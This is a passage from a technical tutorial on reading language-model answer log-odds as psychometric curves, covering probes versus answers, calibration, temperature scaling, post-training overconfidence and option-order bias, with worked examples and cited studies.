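These examples affect some of Kumaran and colleagues' results more than others. In the shape task, they measured strength from the model's own boundary, which avoids most of the problem of constant bias. In the contrast task, the PSE was 0.019, small compared with the 0.088 between the points at which the model chose "right" 25% and 75% of the time. Constant bias is a bigger concern in the city task, where the PSE was −0.79. Swapping the letters in the contrast task stops a preference for M or V from moving the PSE, but the preference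 then appears as a difference between items, as in the jar example. Averaging each image's log-odds over both letter assignments would remove most of this difference, and Kumaran and colleagues did this for CLEVR.

A more direct test is to vary an irrelevant feature and compare items with the same log-odds. If L contains all the information that the prompt provides about the answer, the relation between L and the correct answer should not depend on the order of the jars. In the example with the order preference, log-odds of +1 mean that B has 20 extra beans if the prompt lists A first, but that A has 40 extra if it lists B first. Adding order to a regression of the correct answer on L would therefore greatly improve the predictions. The same test would work with city names, where the added variable could be a city's fame.

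Stimulus strength is not a suitable feature for this test. A noisy observer does not know the true strength, so strength can improve the predictions even if L is a perfect copy of the observer's measurement. The increase from 0.907 to 0.926 in Qwen's contrast task is therefore not evidence of a heuristic.

### Posterior probability or raw evidence

Log-odds that pass such a test could still represent either the posterior probability that the answer is correct, which takes into account how reliable the evidence is, or the raw strength of the evidence, unadjusted for reliability. When reliability is constant, both quantities rank all trials in the same order, so all four signatures look the same. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish between the two quantities.

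Suppose the raw evidence favours A by 3 nats and the stimulus strengths are spread evenly over a wide range. A is then correct with probability Φ(3/3), or 84%, if σ is 3, but only Φ(3/6), or 69%, if σ is 6. If a model's log-odds equal the raw evidence, they are 3 nats in both cases, so its accuracy at that value falls from 84% to 69%. If they equal the posterior log-odds, they are 1.67 nats in the first case and 0.81 in the second, and a given value always corresponds to the same accuracy.

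The experiment therefore has to vary reliability separately from stimulus strength. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (Adler and Ma, 2018) made the same point about research on people, and noted that Sanders and colleagues' experiment could not determine whether human confidence is Bayesian. Kumaran and colleagues recommend varying reliability in this way for language models and comparing the competing accounts numerically.

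In the jar task, the prompt could describe the numbers as estimates and state their standard errors. Suppose the estimates are 120 beans for A and 100 for B, the errors are independent and normal, and nothing else is known about the jars. If each estimate has a standard error of 5 beans, the probability that A holds more is 99.8% (log-odds of about 6.1). If each has a standard error of 20 beans, the probability is 76% (log-odds of 1.15). A model that gives the same log-odds in both cases is responding only to the difference between the numbers. If its log-odds fall, the researcher still has to check the size of the fall at several differences and standard errors. Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, point out that observers may also judge their uncertainty from simple cues in the stimulus. Similarly, a model that always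 subtracted 2 nats when the prompt contained the word "estimate" would become less confident without calculating a probability.

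## Evidence the model represents but its answer does not use

Suppose a model's log-odds in the jar task stay near −0.4 nats whether jar A holds 80 beans or 120. The model may lack information about which jar holds more, or it may have that information but not use it in its answer. The curve is flat in both cases, so researchers distinguish them by examining the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers (often several thousand long) that it computes for each token at every layer.

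### Comparing a probe with the answer

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the prompt from a hidden state h. Its score is

s = w · h + b.

The researcher fits the probe's weights w and constant b by logistic regression on items with known correct answers, then tests the probe on other items. In the jar task, the probe would have to separate prompts with more beans in A from those with more in B.

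The answer log-odds have a similar form. As Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, point out, for two single-token answers

L = u · h_final,

where h_final is the last hidden state before the output and u is the difference between the model's output weights for the two tokens. Both methods therefore reduce a hidden state to one number. The model's training has already fixed u, whereas the researcher chooses w to match the correct answers and can apply it at any layer.

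The scale of a probe's scores depends on the settings of the regression, so its slope in units per bean cannot be compared with a slope in nats. The AUC (the AUROC of the previous section) avoids this problem because it depends only on how the scores order the items. Here it compares the two classes of items instead of correct trials and errors, and it converts to sensitivity by

d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

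An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and 0.76 gives about 1.

Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. Its log-odds for YES still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe, so they contained most of the information the probe found. The greedy answer never changed because the log-odds averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A curve fitted to greedy answers can therefore be flat even when the log-odds vary with the evidence, so it makes sense to plot the log-odds before training a probe.

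If the log-odds are flat too, a probe can help show whether the model represents the evidence. In another of Villuri and colleagues' tasks, the same model judged where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. The AUC was 0.538 for the log-odds and 0.581 for the probe, so there was little information for the answer to use. With two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the log-odds and 0.704 for the probe, which suggests that the answer did not use some of the available information.

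Other researchers have reported larger gaps. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual questions, probes outperformed scores based on the model's outputs in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by an average of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials a model got wrong. However, when models write longer answers, a probe may succeed just by detecting visible features of the text, such as its length and format. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions themselves, ten such features predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did.

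### Limits of probes

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the weaknesses of probing. The most important one here is that a probe measures whether information is available in a hidden state, not whether the model uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) emphasises. In the jar task, a hidden state might contain the two bean counts separately. A probe that gives one count a weight of +1 and the other −1 would then calculate the difference itself, even if the model never compares the jars.

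A probe may also use information that has little to do with the question. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still identified valid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Many false conclusions evidently looked implausible on their own. For false conclusions that used the same words in swapped roles, the AUC fell to 0.592 without the premises but was 0.915 with them.

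A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the information may be at another position in the prompt or in a form that a linear classifier cannot decode. Activation patching gives stronger evidence about whether the model uses the information. The researcher replaces some hidden states during a computation and observes whether the answer changes.

### Human or AI authorship

Laubrock's authorship study compared probes with answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The German texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. People wrote some of them, and AI models wrote counterparts on the same topics. Laubrock trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms, and tested them on texts from other sources. A positive d′ means AI texts tend to receive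 higher scores for "AI" than human texts.

| Texts | Probes | Answers of base models | Answers of post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.22 | −0.71 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | +0.03 | −0.21 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | +0.22 | −0.03 |

(The values are median d′. Those for the answers come from the plain prompt.)

The probes separated the texts well, although the models' answers were often near or below chance. On the textbook summaries, the probes' d′ came close to 3.73, the maximum for this number of texts. But a classifier using only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the typical probe. The probe results therefore show that ordinary differences in vocabulary and style survive in the hidden states, but they do not require any deeper representation of authorship.

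The probes also had an advantage, because their training labels showed which features went with AI authorship in each collection. When Laubrock put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, the answers for the chat messages improved reliably in 8 of 11 model conditions. Part of the problem was therefore that the models lacked information about which features to use.

Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons on the same prompt. The average change was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11), and two of the six model families hardly changed. Over three versions of the prompt, the average change was −0.29, but sensitivity fell with every version in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The decline is therefore better supported as an average than for any particular model and type of text.

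### Sensitivity below zero

The post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.24. When one AI text and one human text were paired at random, the model's log-odds for "AI" were higher for the AI text only about 24% of the time.

A criterion effect cannot produce this result. A bias toward "human" subtracts the same amount b from every text's log-odds, and

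L_AI − b > L_human − b

holds for exactly the same pairs as L_AI > L_human. The bias could make the model call every text human, but the AUC would not change. On a psychometric curve, a bias moves the PSE, whereas a negative d′ corresponds to a downward slope.

This argument requires a d′ calculated from the AUC, as Laubrock's was. If the two distributions differ in width, the formula based on hits and false alarms, z(H) − z(FA), can give a negative d′ solely because of where the criterion lies. For example, let the log-odds have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for AI texts, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for human texts. The AUC is 0.81, but with a criterion of 2.5, z(H) − z(FA) = −3 − (−2.5) = −0.5. Extreme criteria were common in this study, where the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions with the plain prompt.

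These models may apply the same idea of AI writing to every text. That is a simpler explanation than supposing that they represent the correct answer and report the opposite. On the chat messages, several post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the human messages contained more long words and adjectives. The features that helped distinguish AI from human text also differed between collections. In Gemma 3, a probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chat messages in reverse, with a median d′ of −0.46.

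Laubrock tested this explanation by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model with about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts. With correct labels, the d′ of its answers rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 after training with random labels. On the chat messages it fell to −0.58, versus −0.21 with random labels, even though a probe could still separate them with a d′ of 1.32. Training had taught the model to use features that worked for news but led to wrong answers on chats.

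### Negated statements

In a second experiment, the models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." There were 748 pairs of one true and one false statement, so d′ could be at most 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
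| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Here, post-training repaired the answers of four models. The values for the two Gemma base models are less certain because their answer mass was low. Laubrock also trained a probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, this probe tended to score false negated statements higher than true ones (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43), apparently because it detected whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the negation. The models' answers may have been based on the same information, but he did not test this for individual statements.

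Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model imitates example answers, had already repaired both models. To find where the repair took place, Laubrock used activation patching, copying hidden states from the fine-tuned Apertus model into its base model at layer 16 of 32. Copying the states at the positions after the statement raised d′ from −0.87 to 4.15, the maximum for the 300 pairs in this test, while copying the states of the statement itself had no effect. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly changed how Apertus used the statement. In OLMo 2, however, copying the statement's own states at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair, so fine-tuning had also changed how that model encoded the statement.

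### Number comparison and the Weber fraction

Cacioli's *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* compares internal states with answers when the stimulus is a quantity. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference that an observer can reliably detect is a fixed proportion of the quantity. This proportion is the Weber fraction. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can just distinguish 120 beans from 100, or 1,200 from 1,000. If the log-odds depend on the ratio of the quantities, so that L = k ln(A/B), and the threshold is 75% correct, then

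Weber fraction = exp(ln 3 / k) − 1,

and 0.20 corresponds to a k of about 6.

Cacioli recorded hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and measured the distances between those states. In the upper half of each network, he compared linear spacing with logarithmic spacing, in which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Logarithmic spacing fitted better in all 16 layers. It also fitted better for durations and physical distances, though a power function sometimes fitted durations better still.

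The two models' answers were less alike. When comparing expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama had a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the 0.10 to 0.25 range that Cacioli gives for people. Mistral's was 0.53, but its accuracy followed the absolute difference between the numbers more closely than their ratio, so a Weber fraction does not describe it well.

Llama's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36, so the smallest number of beans it could tell from 100 might be anywhere from 104 to 136. Cacioli attributes this wide interval to having only five baseline quantities. The shallow curve also contributes. Accuracy rose only from 75.2% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89.2% at a ratio of 3. With 250 comparisons per ratio, accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, and on a curve this shallow, an error of that size changes the estimated threshold ratio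 by roughly 20%.

The estimated Weber fraction of 0.20 is also hard to reconcile with these accuracies. A logistic curve with that Weber fraction and no lapses would predict about 57% correct at a ratio of 1.05 and 99.9% at a ratio of 3. The comparison is approximate because Cacioli corrected the Weber fraction for position bias, but the mismatch is large. Llama may interpret some expressions correctly at any ratio and misread others even when the quantities are very different.

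For durations and physical distances, both models scored about chance (47% to 50%), despite the logarithmic spacing. The questions mixed units, so the models may have failed to convert units, to compare quantities, or both. To compare "1 year" with "200 days", for example, a model has to convert one of them first. In the hidden states, equal quantities in different units were less similar than different quantities in the same unit, so the models may never have represented these quantities on a common scale that their answers could have used. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit in this case but did not, arguing that it would not change the overall verdict on his hypothesis.

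Even for numbers, the layers with the clearest spacing may not be the ones that determine the answer. At layer 5, shifting Llama's hidden states along a direction associated with larger numbers changed its answers about 4 times as much as shifting them in random directions. At layer 23, where the spacing was clearest, it changed them only 1.2 times as much. The direction came from a probe with 4,096 weights fitted to only 26 numbers, so other directions could have fitted equally well.

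### One question in one format

The way a question is asked can change the result even when the stimuli stay the same. In the negation experiment, the Apertus base model's d′ was −0.88 when the question came before the statement and −2.13 when it came after. Cacioli's original number-comparison prompt produced 50% accuracy and a position bias. When he labelled the options A and B and used the models' chat format, Llama answered 78.5% of the same comparisons correctly.

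Laubrock's and Cacioli's studies are single-author preprints on small open models, and the gap between probes and answers may be narrower in larger ones. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the probe's advantage in AUC fell from 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version. A curve fitted to answer log-odds describes how a model answers one question in one format, which may differ from what it encodes about the stimulus. If the curve is flat, the answer did not vary with the number of beans, but the model may still encode which jar holds more.

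## How temperature, miscalibration and post-training change the slope

A slope in nats per bean depends on both how strongly the number of beans affects the answer and the scale of the model's logits. If training doubled every logit, the slope would double too, but the model would be no better at comparing jars. Post-training often increases this scale, and researchers change it when they set a temperature. We can call a slope too steep or too shallow only by comparing the model's probabilities with one of two standards for what they should be.

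### Correct answers and changes in evidence

The more common standard compares a model's probabilities with how often its answers are correct. In the definition of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p

for every p, where the confidence is the probability of the chosen answer. Out of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and calculates

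ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |accuracy_m − mean confidence_m|,

where n_m of the N answers fall into bin m. A model that is always 90% confident and 70% correct has an ECE of 0.20.

The other standard applies to changes in a model's log-odds. By Bayes' rule, an ideal observer responds to new evidence by adding the log of the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one answer, to its previous log-odds. The same evidence should therefore shift a model's log-odds by that amount, measured in nats.

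A model can meet either standard and fail the other. If it gives A and B 50% each on every jar question, and A is correct half the time, its ECE is zero, but its curve is flat. Another model's log-odds for A might exceed the ideal observer's by 1 nat on every item. Each extra bean then shifts the log-odds by the right amount, but the model gives A 73% when the evidence is balanced. Correctness over a large set of questions is weak evidence that the slope for one kind of stimulus is right.

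### What rescaling changes

Dividing the logits by T divides a single item's slope β by T but leaves its PSE unchanged. At T = 2, the jar task's slope falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the probabilities still cross one half at +4 beans.

Slopes from two models can be compared as sensitivities only if their log-odds have the same scale. Suppose one model has a slope of 0.1 nats per bean and a standard deviation of 3 nats between items, while another has a slope of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 8. The second model's curve is twice as steep for a single item, but the first model is better at telling 110 beans from 90. Its d′ is 0.1 × 20/3 = 0.67, compared with 0.2 × 20/8 = 0.50 for the second. Dividing each slope by the standard deviation between items cancels any scale factor that multiplies both.

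Calculating d′ from the AUC also removes it, because applying the same strictly increasing transformation to every item doesn't change their ranking. Different transformations can change it. If one item's log-odds of 2 are divided by T = 1 and another's log-odds of 3 are divided by T = 2, the results are 2 and 1.5, and the order is reversed.

Changing the temperature can shift the PSE of a curve averaged over items, even when each item's PSE stays fixed. Suppose two-thirds of the templates have log-odds of 0.1x + 1 and the rest have 0.1x − 2. Their PSEs are −10 and +20 beans at any temperature. The mean probability of A crosses one half at about −1.6 beans at T = 1 and −0.3 at T = 2.5, while the share of greedy choices crosses it at −10. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out more generally in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a higher temperature spreads out the probabilities for each input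 but can have unexpected effects on the average share of each class. If the deviations between items are symmetric, temperature does not move the pooled PSE.

### Spellings and longer answers

The rule that temperature divides the log-odds is exact for two single tokens. If each answer has several spellings, the log-odds at temperature T are

L_T = log Σ_(i in A) exp(z_i/T) − log Σ_(j in B) exp(z_j/T),

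and the T inside the sums does not factor out. In the earlier example with three spellings of "True" and two of "False", the summed log-odds are 0.74 at T = 1. At T = 2 they are 0.65, although half of 0.74 is 0.37. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities of the spellings, which favours the answer with more of them.

If the relative shares of the spellings stay the same at every stimulus strength, the slope is still exactly β/T, but the log-odds gain a constant of 0.28 nats. At a slope of 0.05 nats per bean, this constant moves the PSE by 5.7 beans. If the shares vary between items, the ranking of the items, and therefore d′, can change slightly too.

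Answers of several tokens cause a similar problem, because software applies the temperature separately at each step. Suppose the second token of an answer has a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative has 0.4. At T = 2 these become 0.55 and 0.45, so the token's log-probability goes from −0.51 to −0.60. Dividing the original log-probability by T would give −0.26. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token language model in which raising the temperature at each step can make the whole text less random, because it moves probability to a first token whose continuation is almost certain.

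Rescaling after scoring avoids these complications. The researcher adds up the probabilities of the spellings at T = 1, calculates the answer log-odds, and then divides by T. The original logits aren't needed, since Mattei and Loureiro show that dividing log-probabilities by T and normalising again gives the same result as dividing logits. Rescaling also leaves the answer mass unchanged, whereas raising the sampling temperature can reduce it. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), no model gave valid outputs more than 30% of the time at a sampling temperature of 3, and almost no outputs were valid at 5.

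### Fitting a temperature to correct answers

Temperature scaling is a method for correcting overconfidence after training. The researcher takes a set of labelled items that the model was not trained on and chooses the T that maximises the probability of the correct answers:

T̂ = argmin_T −(1/n) Σ log p_T(y_i | x_i)

Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on image and text classifiers. In a 110-layer network, it reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. It doesn't affect accuracy because it leaves the greedy answers unchanged. They also suggested that networks become overconfident because, once they classify nearly all their training examples correctly, they can reduce their training loss further only by becoming more confident.

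Temperature scaling divides the slope of a psychometric curve by T̂, which depends on the difficulty of the items as well as on the model. For example, suppose the jar task has a PSE of zero and a standard deviation σ of 3 nats between items, and that half the items have x extra beans in A and half have x extra in B. The correct log-odds are then 2mL/σ², with m = 0.1x, as calculated in the section on decision variables, so the best temperature is σ²/(2m).

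| Difference in beans | Accuracy | Fitted T | Slope after scaling (nats per bean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 4.5 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 75% | 2.25 | 0.044 |
| 40 | 91% | 1.125 | 0.089 |
| 60 | 98% | 0.75 | 0.133 |

The model and its log-odds are the same in every row. The model is overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easiest ones, so the scaled slope varies sixfold with the researcher's choice of stimuli. A mixture of difficulties gives a slope in between. There is no particular reason to expect a temperature from a general test such as MMLU to be right for jars.

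Fitting a temperature fails when the model makes no errors. In the original five-item jar table, the model favours the fuller jar on every item except the one with equal jars, which has no correct answer. Mattei and Loureiro prove that without any errors the best temperature is zero, which would turn the gradual curve into a step. They mention two remedies: forbidding temperatures below 1 or smoothing the labels slightly.

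Platt scaling replaces L with aL + b, where a and b are both fitted. Using it before estimating the PSE can remove the bias that the experiment was meant to measure. In the jar task, with a PSE of +4 beans and items at ±20, the best fit is a = 0.44 and b = 0.18, which moves the PSE to exactly zero.

Temperature scaling leaves such a bias in place, and an ordinary calibration plot may not show it. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to Qwen 2.5 7B's log-odds for each visual task and found good calibration on 2,000 held-out trials per task, even in the size task, where the model was clearly biased against the answer "below". Their confidence score used only the absolute value of the log-odds, so the plot pooled both answers. Overconfidence in one answer can then partly cancel underconfidence in the other.

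Temperature can also be fitted to people's answers instead of to correct answers. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* chose the temperatures that brought models' answer probabilities closest to the distribution of people's answers. Larger models needed higher temperatures because they put almost all their probability on one option. If models and people had similar slopes after such a fit, the fitting would be partly responsible.

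### Overconfidence after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that a model looked very miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. A single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on several tests. If the same correction applied to the jar task, a slope of 0.25 nats per bean would become 0.1. The paper warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature could undo.

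*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) as finding that post-training damages calibration even when accuracy improves. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's log-probabilities. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues report that the size of the shift varies, so they predict a separate temperature for each token. A temperature that varies with the stimulus would change a psychometric curve's shape as well as its slope.

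More recent measurements show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. It tested each post-trained model with the base model's plain prompt and again in the model's own chat format, which separated the effect of training from that of the format.

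| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training raised the ECE by 13 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7, and the chat format added almost 3 more points to the ECE and 1.1 to accuracy. Gemma 3 4B's ECE of 0.42 in the chat format is about the same as its error rate, as one would expect if it were nearly certain of every answer. The ECE rose less in the larger model of each family. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for the newest systems.

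*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why base models start out well calibrated. A model that is 70% confident on questions it answers correctly only 60% of the time could reduce its prediction error by giving less probability to its most probable answer on those questions. Pretraining minimises prediction error, so a base model should learn this correction whenever it can predict in advance how likely it is to give each answer. Reinforcement learning instead optimises a reward, which need not keep the probabilities accurate.

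Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters by sampling answers at T = 1 and grouping them by meaning. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. This fits the theory, since a model may not be able to predict its conclusion before it has worked through the problem. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any of these formats.

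Some of the miscalibration is a bias, which temperature scaling cannot remove. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed models each of the four options separately and measured the probability that the model would call it true. Only a quarter of the options were correct, but Gemma 3 4B's ECE in the chat format was 0.65, so it must have called many wrong options true with high confidence. Dividing log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign, so no temperature could bring the probabilities for those wrong options below one half. Across the six models, the probability of calling an option true was 16 percentage points higher on average when the prompt presented the option as the model's own answer than when it presented it as the user's. On a psychometric curve, such effects would move the PSE.

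Post-training also increased the spread of the log-odds in Laubrock's authorship study. Among texts of the same class, the standard deviation of the log-odds ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 nats in the base models and from 0.61 to 2.89 nats in the post-trained ones. Sensitivity fell on average, as described earlier, so the larger log-odds did not reflect better discrimination, though comparing slopes in nats could easily have suggested that they did.

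### A stated base rate

For most stimuli, nobody knows how far an ideal observer's log-odds should move. Laubrock found a case in which the answer is simple. He added a sentence to the authorship prompt stating that about 20% of the texts in the study came from an AI, and in another version 80%. The text itself stays the same, so its likelihood ratio does too, and only the prior log-odds change:

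ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77 nats

The log-odds of every text should therefore rise by 2.77 nats.

In the six base models, the average shift was between 0.18 and 1.40 nats, or 6% to 51% of the ideal value. It was nearly the same for every text, as it should be. In five of the six post-trained models, the shift was between 3.67 and 10.93 nats, up to 3.9 times the ideal value, and it varied much more from text to text. In the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, the shift was 1.21 nats, compared with 1.17 in its base model.

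These numbers depend on the prompt's wording. When Laubrock named the share of human texts first, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 nats in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B and from 5.39 to 4.37 in OLMo 2. He ran this version on only three model families, and it did not change which of their models shifted too little or too much. For Gemma 3 4B, reaching the ideal shift of 2.77 nats would take a temperature of 3.8 with the original prompt and 2.0 with the reworded one, so no single temperature would correct both.

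Part of the change occurs because post-training increases the scale of the log-odds. To account for this, Laubrock divided each shift by the standard deviation of the log-odds among texts of the same class. Base models then shifted by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and post-trained models by 2.0 to 5.3, a much smaller difference than in nats. This relative shift still rose with post-training in five families and fell in OLMo 3 Think. With the other wording, it rose from 0.8 to 4.2 in Gemma 3 4B but barely changed in OLMo 2, from 2.5 to 2.4. There is good evidence that post-training increases the response to a base rate in nats, but less certain evidence that it makes the base rate count for more relative to the text.

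Laubrock treats the 2.77 nats as a reference point, not a rule that every sensible judge must follow. The figure applies only if one reads the log-odds as the model's posterior log-odds, and a judge might have good reasons to give a stated share less weight.

The same test could be run on jars by stating how often A holds more beans. An ideal shift of 2.77 nats would raise the whole line without changing its slope. If the slope were 0.1 nats per bean, the PSE would move by about 28 beans. Dividing all log-odds by 2 would halve both the shift and the slope, so the PSE would still move by about 28 beans. Like Laubrock's division by the standard deviation, the movement of the PSE measures how much the base rate counts relative to the other evidence, regardless of the logits' scale.

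### When temperature changes the answer

In people, a change in rewards or base rates can move the criterion without affecting sensitivity. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (March 2026), Cacioli tested whether temperature does the same in language models. Two post-trained models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct) and one base model (Llama-3-8B) each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing between two.

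The evidence score was the average log-probability per token of the answer the model wrote. Cacioli treated correct answers as signal and wrong ones as noise, so the AUC measures how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones. The criterion therefore concerns confidence in an answer, not a preference for A or B. He had registered the prediction that temperature would move the criterion but not change the AUC.

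The criterion did move, from about −2.9 at the lowest temperature to as high as −1.4 at the highest. But the AUC also rose in all six combinations of model and question set, by 0.071 to 0.146, far more than the 0.016 he had allowed for. Accuracy fell as temperature rose. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, raising T from 0.1 to 2.0 lowered the base model's accuracy from 59.2% to 33.6% and raised its AUC from 0.751 to 0.857.

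Cacioli attributes this to temperature changing which answer the model writes, and with it the evidence score. Higher temperatures also spread out the scores. Accuracy can fall while the AUC rises. For example, suppose that on each of 100 questions, a model gives its most probable answer a probability of 0.8 and one alternative 0.2. The most probable answer is correct on 60 questions, and the alternative is always wrong. Let the score be the probability at T = 1 of the answer the model writes.

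With greedy choice, the model gives 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, all with a score of 0.8, so the AUC is 0.5. With sampling at T = 1, it gives on average 48 correct and 32 wrong answers with a score of 0.8, plus 20 wrong alternatives with a low score. The AUC rises to 0.69 without any gain in the model's knowledge, because the low scores make the wrong alternatives easy to detect. Accuracy drops to 48%.

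The absolute values from this study need some caution. A manual check showed that the scoring program had marked 30.1% of correct answers as wrong, often because the answer used a name missing from the program's list. The score also depends on how fluent an answer is. When Cacioli scored fixed texts, the models' own wrong answers were about as probable as the correct answers, or more probable, and the score hardly separated the two. Randomly chosen wrong answers were much less probable than correct ones, with a sensitivity of 1.7 to 3.4. The rise in AUC with temperature is better supported because it appeared with both question sets.

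None of this happens when a researcher rescales the log-odds of two fixed answers, because no new answer with its own score can appear and the AUC stays the same. The situation is closer to Cacioli's experiment when a model writes out its reasoning before choosing A or B, because the log-odds depend on the reasoning, which can change with the temperature. The researcher must then run the model again to get the curve at another temperature, whereas the curve for direct answers can be calculated from the recorded log-odds.

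## Option order and answer labels as shifts of the response criterion

When both jars in the original jar task hold 100 beans, the model gives jar B a probability of about 60%. This could come from the letter B, the jar's position as the second option, or the numbers. A researcher can find out which by changing the prompt, because the order and letters of the options are unrelated to the number of beans.

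To keep the jars distinct from their letters, call the jar that always holds 100 beans the reference jar and the other one the test jar. Let L be the log-odds of whichever answer stands for the test jar. A simple model is

L = a(x − τ) + s·p + t·ℓ

The first term is the evidence from the numbers, with slope a and PSE τ. The sign s is +1 if the prompt lists the test jar first and −1 if second, so p is the position bias in nats toward the first option. The sign t is +1 if the test jar is labeled A and −1 if it is labeled B, so ℓ is the label bias toward A.

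Within any one prompt format, the last two terms add up to a constant b. Setting L to zero gives

PSE = τ − b/a,

so the bias moves the PSE by −b/a. With b = −0.4 nats and a slope of 0.1 nats per bean, the PSE moves up by 4 beans, as in the original table. In a model with a slope of 0.05, the same bias moves it by 8 beans. Anyone who compared only the PSEs would call the second model twice as biased, although its preference is equally strong in nats. Dong and colleagues met this problem in their questions about tools. In several model families, the crossing point of the fitted curve drifted toward zero as models grew, and they attribute part of the drift to the steeper slopes of the larger models.

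A constant bias mainly affects choices on uncertain items. A bias of 0.5 nats toward the test jar changes a greedy choice only if the log-odds without the bias are between −0.5 and 0. If the standard deviation between items is 3 nats, this is true of about 7% of items at the PSE and 1% of items 60 beans below it.

### Two orders and four prompts

The usual control is to run every item twice with the options swapped, while A remains the letter of the first option. Writing E for the evidence term, the two results are

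L₁ = E + (p + ℓ) and L₂ = E − (p + ℓ).

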